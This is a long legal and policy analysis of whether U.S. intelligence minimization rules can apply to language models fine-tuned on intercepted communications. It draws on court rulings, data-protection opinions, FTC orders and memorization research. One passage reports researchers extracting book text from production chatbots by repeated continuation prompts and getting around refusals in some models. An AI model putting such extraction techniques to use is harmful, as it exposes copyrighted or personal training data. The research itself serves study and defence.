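Intelligence rules assume that information is held in separate records that staff can tag, search, share and delete. Feldman, a law student at Yale, argues that a trained model contains no such records. He then tries to apply the Defense Department's guidelines on U.S. person information to a fine-tuned model.

The guidelines generally allow the Department to keep unevaluated information about U.S. persons for up to five years. If one document in the training set has to be deleted, the agency may have to discard the whole model, because nobody can reliably remove one document's influence from billions of weights without retraining.

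The rules on sharing fit models even worse. They limit who may receive the information, which would seem to require every user of a model to have clearance for the entire training set, even if the model never showed any of it. Before an agency shares a large volume of unevaluated data, senior officials must also certify that a smaller amount would not do, but there is no way to share only part of a model.

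The guidelines require each search query to be narrow and to have a written justification. Feldman objects that a prompt does not search for anything, because the model generates an answer statistically and there is no stored record to find.

He predicts that cautious agency lawyers will respond by avoiding in-house training. Agencies would then either depend on commercial models whose training data they cannot inspect or connect a model to an outside store of documents, which he considers legally safer but less capable. He thinks this trades a manageable privacy risk for a security risk that is much harder to manage.

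In the short term, he proposes a safe harbor, meaning lighter duties for models that meet set conditions. Developers would have to show that the model does not memorize its training data, have testers try to make it leak, and filter personal identifiers out of its answers. "Compliance should attach to what the user sees," he writes. In the long term, he wants the Attorney General's guidelines to distinguish between storing a document and learning from it.

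He is most persuasive on sharing, where the existing rule gives no workable instruction. On retention, an order to retrain the model without a particular document is clear, so he mainly shows that compliance would be expensive.

Feldman also concedes that models sometimes repeat passages from their training data, and it is hard to argue that a model that does so has only learned from the text. His safe harbor is meant to exclude such models, but he does not specify how many extraction attempts a model must withstand, what failure rate is acceptable, or who should run the tests. A model that reproduced one email in a million might pass a test of its average failure rate, but that would not protect the bookkeeper if the email were hers.

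### Where the guidance is softer than his account

The claim that the guidance shuts down in-house training depends on a stricter reading than the text supports. Feldman writes that agencies "must" take all necessary steps before they modify a model, and that they must coordinate with the Justice Department and ODNI before using FISA data, but the lawyers wrote "should" in both places. He also writes that the lawyers committed to updating the guidance every six months, when they promised only to review it. He treats whether an agency that buys a model has collected the training data as depending on whether it can access that data. The lawyers also mentioned authorization and intent, so an agency that could extract records from a model, but was not allowed to and did not plan to, might still not have collected them.

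A larger difference concerns what the duties apply to. In Feldman's reading, a fine-tuned model inherits the legal status of its training data, so the agency must treat the whole model as a database of that data. But the sentence he relies on requires compliance with the rules on "the covered information." The retention rule applies to the bookkeeper's email if the weights contain it, but the sentence gives no reason to apply the rule to weights that don't. The guidance therefore leaves open the same question as the NSA's procedures.

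Feldman anticipates part of this objection in a footnote, where he considers whether "where applicable" lets agencies decide which duties fit a model. He answers that a risk-averse general counsel would read the duty broadly and the exception narrowly. That is plausible, since a "should" from government lawyers may well be treated as a "must" within an agency. If so, the guidance needs clarifying, which is a smaller change than exempting models from the rules.

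His account of queries is closer to the text, because the lawyers' example applies query rules to the prompts of a fine-tuned model. But those rules need not treat a request to translate a shipping notice the same way as a search for an American's name.

One of his own examples, Defense Llama, also counts against the idea of a ban. Scale AI made it by fine-tuning Meta's Llama model on military doctrine, international humanitarian law and intelligence-community guides, and it is in use on classified networks. Little of that material is likely to be covered information, so an agency can adapt a model to its work without triggering the disputed duties. NSPM-11 also lets agencies customize models or build their own where commercial products are unsuitable. The difficulty arises when the training data includes information about Americans, as a large set of raw intercepts almost certainly would.

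### The civil-liberties case

In July 2026 the national-security law site Just Security published *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*. The article argues that agencies weaken the same rules' retention limits, masking and controls on searches when they run language models over the data they have collected, whether or not they also train on it.

Retention limits have always had an exception for material of intelligence value. In practice, the limits have also relied on a shortage of staff, because people can review only so many messages and the rest are deleted when the retention period ends. The NSA can extend the five-year limit for a whole category of foreign communications, but otherwise it must decide on each message separately. A language model could draft a million of those decisions, with justifications for keeping the messages, far faster than any workforce could,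 and the official who has to approve them might stop reading closely. The five-year limit would still apply, but less data would be deleted under it.

Masking has a different weakness. A request to unmask a name leaves a record, but a model given several reports together might infer from context that the masked person is a bookkeeper at a particular Ohio company. Someone could then identify her without requesting her name, and there might be no record of it.

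The controls on searching for Americans depend on someone typing in a name, email address or other identifier, but a language model can search by meaning. If an analyst asks who has been slow to pay the freight agent, the model may bring up the bookkeeper even though the question doesn't identify her. According to the Just Security article, these protections are weaker for data collected under Executive Order 12333. The FBI, for example, has no specific rules for searching that data for Americans, only a general requirement that searches have a valid purpose.

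These arguments are about what models make possible, and there is no public evidence that an agency has used one to make retention decisions in bulk or unmask Americans. But the search problem follows directly from how the tools work, and the surveillance court's March 2026 ruling on filtering tools suggests judges take it seriously.

The advocacy group Restore the Fourth warns in *Why Bother “Querying” FISA Databases When You Can “Prompt” Instead?* (2026) that agency staff could avoid the logged search system by prompting a language model instead. The group wants Congress to treat each ingestion of a U.S. person's communications by a language model as a query, with the same reporting and warrant requirements.

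After news reports about the Pentagon's negotiations with the AI company Anthropic, the group concluded in early March that Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed in principle to let their models ingest the whole Section 702 database. The reporting it quotes makes a narrower claim, that Anthropic was willing to let the NSA use its technology on classified FISA material. That could mean analyzing a few messages at a time, and it does not establish that anyone trained a model on them.

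Under Restore the Fourth's proposal, an agency that fine-tuned a model on a million raw messages would need a warrant for each one involving an American. The agency would not know which ones those were, because nobody would have reviewed the messages. In practice the rule would prohibit training on raw intercepts, which may be what its supporters want.

### Testing outputs or deleting data

Feldman and the Just Security author do not mention each other, but each position contains an answer to the other.

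Feldman could say that his critics' examples mostly involve models reading stored messages. Those messages still exist as files, so the ordinary rules can still apply to them. The harm comes from the model's answers, when it reveals a hidden name or finds an American without a logged search, and controls on answers address that directly. Removing the bookkeeper's email from the weights would not stop a model with access to the database from identifying her. He could also point out that both sides dislike opaque commercial systems. The Just Security author complains that vendors often treat training data as proprietary and may refuse to show it even to the government. An agency that trains its own model at least knows what data it used.

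The civil-liberties writers could answer that a filter for names does not prevent identification from context, which is also their worry about masking. The safe harbor, as he describes it, does not specify who would verify an agency's tests, and no court supervises collection under Executive Order 12333. The Just Security author notes how readily the executive branch rescinded its own AI framework. A later administration could switch off a filter just as readily, but it could not recover an email that its predecessor had destroyed.

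The surveillance court has given some support to judging systems by what they expose. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* (*Texas Law Review*, 2026) describes its reasoning. In 2023 the court allowed the NSA to exclude automated "processing" from its definition of a query. The judge reasoned that privacy concerns arise when a person or an algorithm inspects or uses retrieved information, not when raw data is sorted into searchable form. The court also accepted a classified NSA system that creates smaller datasets from the raw collection, because analysts still had to submit a proper query to see anything.

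But the court was deciding what counts as a search, whereas retention limits apply even to an email that nobody has opened, searched for or seen. If the limits covered only messages that a user had seen, the NSA could keep every unopened message indefinitely. A test based on a model's outputs therefore suits the duties on querying and sharing, which concern who gets to see the information. To satisfy a duty to destroy, an agency would have to show that nobody could recover the email from the model, including an engineer with full access to the weights. Feldman's safe harbor, with its filters on what reaches the user, does not clearly require this.

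### What agencies must document

Whichever side is right, an agency cannot purge or test a model properly unless it knows what data the model was trained on. Current law requires little documentation of that data. Under 50 U.S.C. § 3334m, the Director of National Intelligence must set minimum standards for documenting training data that is "imputed, augmented, or synthetic," which means data that developers have filled in, altered or generated, but the list does not include ordinary intercepts.

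The statute also calls for rules on when to retrain or retire a model based on its performance, but it does not mention training data that an agency must destroy. It also requires guidelines for tracking which other systems are affected when an agency retrains or withdraws a model, and these would be more useful in a purge.

Intelligence Community Directive 505, published as ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), goes further. Agencies may train models only on synthetic data or on data they obtained and used lawfully. They must enter each model in a central registry, audit it periodically and track its provenance throughout its life. Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, signed the directive three days before the Biden administration ended.

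The directive lets the intelligence community's chief AI officer decide what the registry contains, and it sets the same minimum for documenting training data as the statute. An agency might therefore comply by registering a model as "fine-tuned on Section 702 messages from 2024". If the Justice Department later found that the NSA had wrongly targeted an account, that entry would not show whether the account's 400 messages were in the training set.

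A provision on secrecy may matter more for minimization. Each agency's chief AI officer must determine whether a model could reasonably "reveal or recreate" the classified data it was trained on or given. If so, its answers by default receive the highest classification found in that data. If not, staff classify the answers as they would similar material produced without AI.

ODNI has already adopted something like Feldman's approach to protect secrets, which suggests that agencies could make similar judgments to protect privacy. But an agency that has formally found that a model can recreate classified intercepts would struggle to argue, when it has to purge those intercepts, that the model's weights contain no information from them.

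NSPM-11 has made parts of the directive uncertain, because the directive's rules on risk management and impact assessments refer to NSM-25 and its framework, which no longer exist. The duties to register, audit and document models do not depend on those texts, and the directive also cites the statute as authority. These duties could still change, because the June memorandum requires agencies to revise their policies to match it.

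### What the bills would add

Senator Adam Schiff introduced *S. 4402* (2026) in the U.S. Senate on 27 April. The bill would require the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence to report within 120 days on every use of AI with access to raw FISA data. For each system, they would have to state what data was used to train or fine-tune it, when it first got access, and whether the surveillance court had ruled on its use. The report would go to congressional committees and the court's presiding judge, and an unclassified version would be published online. Before giving any future system access, officials would have to notify the same committees and judge and assess whether the use was lawful.

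Such a report might show whether agencies have trained language models on intercepts. The word "access" in the bill is open to argument, because an agency might claim that a model trained on raw messages no longer has access once it is disconnected from the database. The better reading is that the system had access during training, and the bill's requirement to describe training data supports that reading. The bill covers only FISA, so the report would not reveal a model trained on messages collected under Executive Order 12333.

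The *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* would change the substantive rules. Warren Davidson, Zoe Lofgren and two colleagues introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 12 March 2026, and Senators Wyden, Lee, Warren and Lummis introduced a companion bill in the Senate the same day.

The House text would define a query to include automated searches. It would also restrict access to the results of any search with a "significant purpose" of retrieving information about Americans or people in the United States, even if the search did not name anyone. That would close some of the gap described in Just Security. The question about who was slow to pay the freight agent might still fall outside the restriction, because the analyst was not looking for an American. Agencies would have to log every query and attribute automated ones to the person who caused them.

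Agencies would have to destroy unreviewed Section 702 data within five years of collection, unless they could reasonably determine that it contained nothing to, from or about a protected person. The same limit would cover reviewed information about protected people that was not specifically known to contain foreign intelligence. The only exceptions would be for litigation and certain proceedings and investigations, and each would need a written decision by the Attorney General. For this data, the NSA would lose its current power to extend the period for a whole category of communications, and the open-ended allowance for encrypted messages to or from Americans would end.

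The change in dates would make planning harder for anyone training a model. Unopened messages collected under one certification now reach their retention limit together, in April 2030 for the year that began in April 2024. Under the bill, an agency would have to destroy the first of those messages by April 2029 and each of the rest on its own date over the next twelve months. To keep a model compliant, the agency would need to retire or retrain it by the date of the oldest message, or keep removing messages from it throughout the year. The bill does not define "destroyed," and its retention section does not mention models, so an agency could still argue that deleting the files was enough.

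## Rulings on whether a model contains its training data

No surveillance court is publicly known to have decided whether a model retains the messages an agency used to train it. Copyright courts, privacy regulators and the U.S. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) have given conflicting answers to versions of the question. Some ask whether anyone can extract the data from the weights, others whether the model could reveal something about a person, and others only whether the data helped to build the model.

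### Song lyrics in GPT-4

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. The Munich Regional Court ruled on 11 November 2025 that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained copies of the lyrics (LG München I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, 2025).

Nobody disputed that OpenAI had trained the models on the song lyrics. GEMA's lawyers asked the chatbot simple questions, such as what the chorus of a song was, and it answered without searching the web. The answers were recognizably the lyrics, though some also contained invented verses. The judges ruled out chance because the texts were too long and complex to match by coincidence.

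OpenAI argued that GEMA had provoked the answers. To show that users can do this, OpenAI's lawyers submitted a prompt with thirteen riddles, one of which asked for six times six. The combined answers formed lines from two of the songs. The judges thought the example helped GEMA, because GEMA had only needed to ask for the song.

Under German case law, a copy is any physical fixation of a work that can directly or indirectly make it perceptible to the human senses. The EU directive behind the German statute covers copies by any means and in any form.

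The court held that the model's ability to produce word sequences that recognizably reproduced the lyrics was sufficient for fixation. OpenAI objected that nobody could point to a separate record of any song in the model, but the court answered that the law did not require one. An MP3 file leaves out much of the original recording and is still a copy, and some JPEG files scatter the information about a picture across the whole file. The judges did not decide how memorization works, and it made no difference to them whether it was called storage or, as OpenAI preferred, a reflection of patterns learned from the entire training set.

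The court held that a chatbot and a screen were enough to meet the perception requirement. It added that a copy can exist even if extracting it takes special knowledge, such as full access to the weights.

The judges did not treat all training as copying. German law has an exception for text and data mining, which lets developers copy works to analyze them. Developers may keep the results of that analysis in the weights, such as rules of syntax, common terms and connections of meaning. The exception does not cover lyrics that the model can reproduce. The judges wrote that if developers cannot prevent memorization, the exception does not cover training on protected works at all.

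The court's reasoning is less secure for songs where the chatbot reproduced only a passage correctly. The court defined memorization as the complete transfer of training data into the weights, but the chatbot correctly reproduced only four lines of "Männer", totaling 15 words, and a 25-word chorus from "36 Grad". The court held that these passages were protected works in themselves, which was enough for copyright but doesn't show that the rest of either song was in the model.

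The court forbade OpenAI to reproduce the lyrics in its models, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. OpenAI asked for six months to comply, but the judges refused because the company had known of the problem since GEMA's warning letter a year earlier and, by its own account, could have trained a new model in six months.

The ruling is not final. Förster (2026), a law professor, described it in lecture slides from April as a first-instance judgment under appeal, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the appeal as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. The judges acknowledged that no higher court had settled the law and that scholars had no clearly prevailing view.

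The same court has since extended its approach to music. In LG München I (2026), decided on 31 July, it forbade the music generator Suno to copy six musical works in Germany by storing them "in the form of parameters or other data structures." GEMA's staff had entered the original lyrics, a style and the title, then compared the resulting melodies. They entered the same prompt 176 times for one song and four times for another, and said they submitted the results that showed the infringement most clearly. The court again compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026).

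### Photographs in Stable Diffusion

One week before the GEMA ruling, the High Court in London reached the opposite result in a case about an image generator. Getty Images accused Stability AI of training Stable Diffusion on millions of its photographs. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* recounts that Getty dropped its claims about the outputs, and also dropped its claims about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Its remaining copyright claim was that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported into the country.

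IRIS Merlin (2026) sets out the test, which required that Stability had imported or dealt in the model, that the model was both an "article" and an "infringing copy," and that the company knew or had reason to believe it was an infringing copy. The judge accepted that an article can be intangible. Paul, Weiss trace this conclusion to the statute's references to electronic storage and to earlier British and European cases. So a file of weights can in principle be an infringing copy under English law.

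Getty's claim failed on the next question, whether the weights were an infringing copy. Chambers explains that British law also counts an article as an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the weights met this definition, whatever they contained. The judge held that an infringing copy must have contained a copy at some point, and Adde (2026) reports in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that the judge found these weights never had. The judge called them "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt."

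The London judge was not resolving a dispute about memorization, even though the ruling sounds like a direct answer to the Munich court. William Fry point out that Getty did not claim that the model stored any of its works. The judge therefore did not have to weigh evidence of photographs recovered from the weights, whereas the Munich judges had evidence of recovered lyrics. The two courts might have agreed about a model that demonstrably reproduced its training data.

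Getty obtained permission to appeal in December 2025. It argues that an infringing copy need not be an actual copy, and the High Court judge who granted permission saw "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and software, Tobitt (2025) reported. Hogan Lovells lists the appeal as pending. If Getty wins, how a developer made the weights could matter in English law even when nobody can extract a photograph from them.

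### When a memorized work is in the model

The Munich judges cited *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), an American essay by the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann. The essay defines memorization in terms that a court can apply. A model has memorized an item of training data if a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that item can be reconstructed from the model.

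On this account, the copying happens during training. When a chatbot prints a memorized article, it reveals text that was already in the weights. A filter that blocks such output is part of the system around the model and does not remove the article from the model itself. How hard a user had to work to extract the text is also irrelevant, because the user's effort did not put it there.

Cooper and Grimmelmann's legal argument relies on the U.S. Copyright Act, which defines copies as material objects in which a work is fixed "by any method" and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, with a machine if necessary. A memorized article in a set of weights meets that definition. They do not conclude that every model infringes copyright, since a copy may be lawful, and they accept that much of what a model learns is not memorization.

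This position is more careful than the claim that learning is not storing, because it allows a model to do both. The phrase "possible to reconstruct" is difficult to apply, because almost any model can produce almost any text if the prompt is detailed enough, as OpenAI's riddles illustrated. A tester has to show that the information came from the weights and not from the prompt.

Wyczik argues in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the Munich court stretched the meaning of reproduction by applying it to memorization that is incidental to training, and that the ruling undermines the purpose of the data mining exception. This is a serious argument about how copyright law should treat a developer who never wanted to keep the lyrics. It is weaker when applied to a purge, because the NSA must destroy domestic messages even if it collected them by honest mistake.

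American courts have not settled the matter either. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a decision on training with copyrighted books, the judge did not analyze whether weights are copies, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The judge considered memorization only as a possible source of harm to the market for the books. The EU's highest court is considering a case about Google's Gemini that concerns the reproduction right and the data-mining exception. Chambers reported that the court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, would give his opinion on 3 September 2026.

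### Personal data in a model

Data protection law resembles minimization rules more than copyright law does, because it protects people. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable person but not anonymous information, so it gives people no right to have anything erased from an anonymous model.

Hamburg's data protection authority took the broadest position in its discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024). It argued that language models do not store personal data, so merely keeping one does not count as processing such data. *Do large language models store personal data?* (poklaszlo, 2024) lists this among the paper's three theses. Under this view, people can still exercise their rights over what goes into a chatbot and what comes out. According to MoFo (2024), Denmark's authority took the same view of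 the weights, and both authorities concluded from it that unlawful training does not make it unlawful to use the finished model.

The Hamburg authority reasoned that training breaks text into fragments and keeps only the relations between them. *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (Bloomberg Tax, 2024) quotes the authority as saying that the result "lacks the necessary direct, targeted association to individuals." But the authority accepted that a chatbot might produce personal data. If a chatbot gives a person's correct birth date without looking it up, the weights are the most likely source of the association between the name and the date. The Munich court rejected a similar argument about fragments 16 months later, though under a different law.

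In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, responded to Ireland's regulator, which had asked when a model counts as anonymous and what follows if a developer trained one unlawfully. EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) sets no general rule that models are or are not anonymous. Regulators should decide case by case, as SCL's *EDPB issues opinion on AI models* (2024) notes.

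The Board set two conditions for a model to count as anonymous. The likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not. A regulator must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Both conditions must hold for every person in the training data, so a low average rate of leakage is not enough.

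The developer has to supply the evidence. The Board expects it to document how it selected and filtered the data, and how the model withstood attacks. The attacks include attempts to make the model repeat training text, and membership inference, a statistical test of whether a particular item was in the training data.

The consequences of building a model on unlawfully processed data depend largely on whether the model still contains personal data. According to A&O Shearman, if the developer has made the model anonymous and its users process no personal data, the original violation should not affect the lawfulness of that use. If personal data remains, the violation can affect later use, including by another company that acquires the model. Regulators can impose fines and, according to CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, order the developer to erase part or all of the dataset or retrain the model.

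Germany's federal data protection commissioner has since stated, in announcing a public consultation, that language models can reproduce personal data from their training data word for word (BfDI, 2025). This is hard to reconcile with Hamburg's view that the weights contain no personal data, but the announcement did not settle the question.

### Orders to delete whole models

The FTC avoids the question of what a model contains by ordering deletion based on whether an algorithm originated from the data. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, dates this remedy to 2019, when the agency ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete the data it had taken from Facebook users and "any algorithms or equations" that originated even partly from that data. Earlier orders had let companies keep the algorithms after deleting the data, according to Weil (2021).

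The FTC turned model deletion into a standard clause with its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. Everalbum had to delete its "Affected Work Product," meaning "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" biometric information from users of its app (quoted in Haislmaier and Sudentas, 2021). Rebecca Slaughter, the FTC's acting chair, compared the order to making a company give up money it had gained by deceiving consumers.

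The FTC gave Everalbum 90 days to delete the models. In January 2022 the company, by then called Paravision, reported to the FTC that it had done so. Mintz (2024) treats the report as proof that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms, but it is the company's own statement, and the public record Mintz describes includes no independent check of the company's computers.

In March 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo accepted a similar order and a $1.5 million penalty over a weight-loss app for children. They had to delete the children's data and any models developed with it, although algorithms were not the real issue in the case, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022). Orders against the education platform Edmodo and the doorbell-camera company Ring followed in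 2023, according to Locke Lord (2024). The FTC announced another against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in December 2023.

These orders are simple to state and easier to carry out than partial removal, because once a company deletes the whole model, nobody has to measure memorization or prove that one person's face is gone from it. But they have limited value as precedent. The companies agreed to the terms in settlements, so no court had to decide whether a small amount of improper data justifies destroying a model.

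### From songs to intercepted emails

On a narrow reading of the NSA's procedures, the duty to destroy does not apply to weights because staff cannot find any item in them. OpenAI made a similar argument in the Munich case, and the German judges held that a copy does not have to be a separate record. An American judge need not follow them, since EU law requires a broad reading of "reproduction" and the NSA's procedures sometimes refer to specific items. But the U.S. statute refers to "information", which supports a reading like the Munich court's.

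Copyright is a poor guide to what must be removed, though. It protects a work's wording but not its facts, while minimization rules protect facts about Americans however they are worded. Suppose a model cannot reproduce the Ohio bookkeeper's email but correctly answers that her company was late in paying a freight agent in Karachi. The Munich court would probably treat that as information a developer may extract, even though it is the part of the email that needs protection for the bookkeeper's sake.

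The tests therefore divide over the same email, even if it were original enough for copyright to protect it:

| Test | The email comes out almost word for word | Only a fact about her comes out | Nothing about her can be recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone recover a copy of the text? (Munich) | The model contains it | The model does not contain it | The model does not contain it |
| Could someone obtain information about her? (EDPB) | The model contains personal data | The model contains personal data | The model contains none of hers |
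| Did her data help to build the model? (FTC) | Delete the model | Delete the model | Delete the model |

The EDPB's test is the closest fit for the general duty to minimize retention. It covers facts as well as text, and a person need not be named to be identifiable. It also considers membership inference, which is inferring whether particular data was used in training. This suits a law that, unlike copyright law, counts the existence of a communication as part of its contents. The test's standard of insignificant likelihood is compatible with the statute, which requires only that procedures be "reasonably designed" to minimize retention.

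The EDPB's test for anonymity applies to the NSA only by analogy, because the GDPR does not govern the agency's intelligence work and the EDPB was not writing about agencies that need secrecy. A model that would count as anonymous at a company might also not count as anonymous at the NSA, because an intelligence agency has more means of identifying people that it is reasonably likely to use. NSA engineers have the full weights, and analysts may hold other records that connect an unnamed bookkeeper to her employer.

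The Hamburg approach would suit an agency that wanted to keep its models, since it regulates their inputs and outputs but not their weights. But like any test based on a model's answers, it cannot account for the NSA's duty to delete messages that nobody has opened.

The FTC's approach has more appeal for the 400 messages from a wrongly targeted account. The NSA should never have had the messages, so it should not keep a benefit from them, and it could decide what to delete using only its training records. But proportion is a problem, because a rule that required deleting the whole model over these messages would require the same over a single one. Each later purge of data used in training could force the NSA to delete another model.

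Slaughter's argument about ill-gotten gains does not fit age-off well, because the agency collected the messages lawfully and has only run out of time to keep them. Deleting the whole model would still be more practical at age-off than after a purge, because the agency would know the deadline and could have a replacement ready. The agency would have no such notice of a purge, and OpenAI said it needed six months to train a new model, which is longer than the roughly 120 days in which the NSA may have to complete the purge. Fine-tuning an existing model again would usually take much less time.

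The cases also differ in who can produce the evidence. GEMA knew which songs to ask for, and the chatbot was open to the public. Many websites had also printed the lyrics, which made memorization more likely. The bookkeeper does not know that the NSA has her email and cannot query its model. If she had to prove that the model contained the email, as GEMA had to prove for the lyrics under copyright law, nobody would bring the case. The EDPB puts that burden on the developer. Under that rule, the NSA would have to show that the chance of recovering anything about her was insignificant for her email, not just for the average message.

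## Experiments on how much training data a model retains

The NSA would have to measure the chance of recovering anything about the Ohio bookkeeper before it could show that the chance was insignificant. Researchers have methods for this, which they have used mostly on books, web pages and public collections of email. They find that models reproduce little of their training text but some of it almost completely, so an average is a poor estimate of how much of any one message can be recovered. The public experiments closest to training on intercepts are those in which researchers fine-tune models on emails or on invented personal records.

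### How researchers test for memorization

The standard test checks for verbatim memorization, which is a model's ability to reproduce training text word for word. A tester takes a 100-token passage from the training data, gives the model the first 50 tokens, and has it generate the next 50 by always choosing the most probable token. The passage counts as memorized if the generated tokens match the original exactly.

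This test misses passages that a model would often produce in ordinary use. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, describe a passage on which the 12-billion-parameter model Pythia failed at the 37th token because the correct token was its second choice. Most chatbots pick tokens partly at random, favoring the more probable ones. Picking tokens this way, the same model had a 16.2 percent chance of producing the whole passage.

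Probabilistic memorization measures this chance. It is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each correct token in turn:

p = p(token 51 | tokens 1–50) × p(token 52 | tokens 1–51) × … × p(token 100 | tokens 1–99)

A tester who has the original text and the weights can calculate p in one pass through the model, without generating anything. One try fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the text comes out at least once is therefore

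1 − (1 − p)^n

At p = 0.162, ten tries give an 83 percent chance of at least one success. If p is only 0.001, a single try will almost certainly fail, but 1,000 tries give a chance of 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63 percent, and 2,995 tries give 95 percent. These figures assume each try starts with the same opening text. Someone without the opening lines of the bookkeeper's email would face different odds, usually much worse.

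Hayes and colleagues deliberately set no general limit on p, because a risk that is tolerable for a stock phrase may be intolerable for personal data. They also point out that someone looking for a phone or card number can often check elsewhere which of many answers is right, so wrong answers provide little protection.

Approximate memorization allows for small differences from the original. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, accept a 50-token continuation if at most five insertions, deletions or substitutions of tokens would turn it into the original. They search the most probable continuations and add up the probabilities of those that are close enough. The total is a minimum figure for the risk of extraction, because they cannot include every acceptable variant when two substitutions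 alone allow more than a trillion variants.

They tried this on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2, a model with 32 billion parameters. (A parameter is a single weight.) The share of passages they could extract depended heavily on the definition:

| | Most probable continuation only | Random choice of tokens, p of at least 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.61% | 1.42% |
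| Up to five token edits | 1.62% | 2.57% |

On Wikipedia pages newer than the model's training data, the rates stayed near zero. The few hits came from standard wording that had already appeared on older pages.

The gap between exact and near-exact reproduction can be much larger for a single passage. In tests of Meta's Llama 2 on *The Great Gatsby*, the model had no chance of reproducing some passages exactly but a more than 85 percent chance of reproducing them almost exactly. Often the only difference was the spacing around a dash. An exact-match test would count such a passage as not retained, even though a spacing error would not hide a person's name.

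### From web text to whole books

Research on extracting training data from models is only a few years old. Carlini and colleagues extracted training text word for word from a language model in 2021. In a 2023 study, they tested prompts of 50 to 500 tokens and found that they could extract more text when the model was larger, the text appeared more often in the training data or the prompt was longer.

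Also in 2023, Nasr and colleagues recovered training text from ChatGPT, which was already in public use. The standard test works badly on chatbots because conversational training makes them less likely to continue a passage. Nasr's team instead used unusual prompts unrelated to the recovered text, and counted only outputs of at least 50 tokens that exactly matched text in a large collection of likely training data. Conversational training had made the training text harder to extract but had not removed it from the model.

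Later work measured the memorization of particular texts rather than averages. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and calculated the probability that a model given the first 50 tokens would produce exactly the last 50. They counted a passage as extractable if that probability was at least 0.1 percent. This threshold is strict because a model must give the correct tokens an average probability of about 87 percent to reach it.

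Most of the models had memorized almost nothing of most of the books. In Llama 3.1 70B, only about 0.6 percent of random passages from the whole collection were extractable. But extractable passages covered about 96 percent of the first Harry Potter book and effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*, compared with less than 0.4 percent of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta. The model generated a nearly exact copy of the whole Harry Potter book when given only its first few words.

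The researchers ran the same test on books published after the models were trained, to check that they were not counting lucky guesses. Nothing came close to the threshold except copyright notices and popular quotations.

Some results depended heavily on prompt length. About 12.5 percent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80 percent with 800-token prompts. A test with short prompts can therefore greatly understate how much text someone who has more of the document could extract.

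Half of the 200 books were a random sample. The researchers chose the rest by hand, partly because they expected models to have memorized more text from popular books. Unlike text from a famous book, the bookkeeper's email does not appear on many websites. If a developer included the email once among trillions of tokens of web text, the result would probably be closer to that for *Sandman Slim* than to that for Harry Potter.

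Commercial products add safeguards around their models. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026) tested four such products in August and September 2025, using thirteen books. They supplied the beginning of a book, asked for a continuation and then kept asking for more. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly.

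The researchers recovered 95.8 percent of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1. They had to get around safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1, but Gemini and Grok complied with the first request. Most runs with other books recovered 10 percent or less. Each figure comes from a single run and the settings differed between models, so the results can't be used to rank them.

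The safeguards helped in some cases, since GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter. But an intelligence agency that trains its own model has the weights and can run them without safeguards. The tests on downloadable models are therefore more relevant to a duty to destroy information.

These experiments do not settle whether a model "contains" a text in the legal sense. Hayes and colleagues use "memorization" only to mean that prompts can make a model generate near copies, and they note that models do not hold bit-for-bit copies of their training data. In the study of books, extraction counts as proof that the text is encoded in the weights. The two positions are compatible because a text can be encoded without being stored bit for bit, as the Munich court's comparison with MP3 files suggests.

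### How much a model can hold

Researchers have also measured how much training data a model's weights can hold. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained small models on sequences of random tokens. Random text has no grammar or facts to learn, so a model can predict it better than chance only by storing it. As the dataset grew, the amount of stored information rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

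This figure gives a rough limit for the NSA's hypothetical model. A million messages of about 2,000 characters each take up 2 GB. A model with 8 billion parameters could hold

8,000,000,000 × 3.6 ÷ 8 = 3,600,000,000 bytes, or 3.6 GB

and an adapter with 40 million parameters could hold

40,000,000 × 3.6 ÷ 8 = 18,000,000 bytes, or 18 MB.

The full model could therefore store every message, at least in principle, while the adapter could not.

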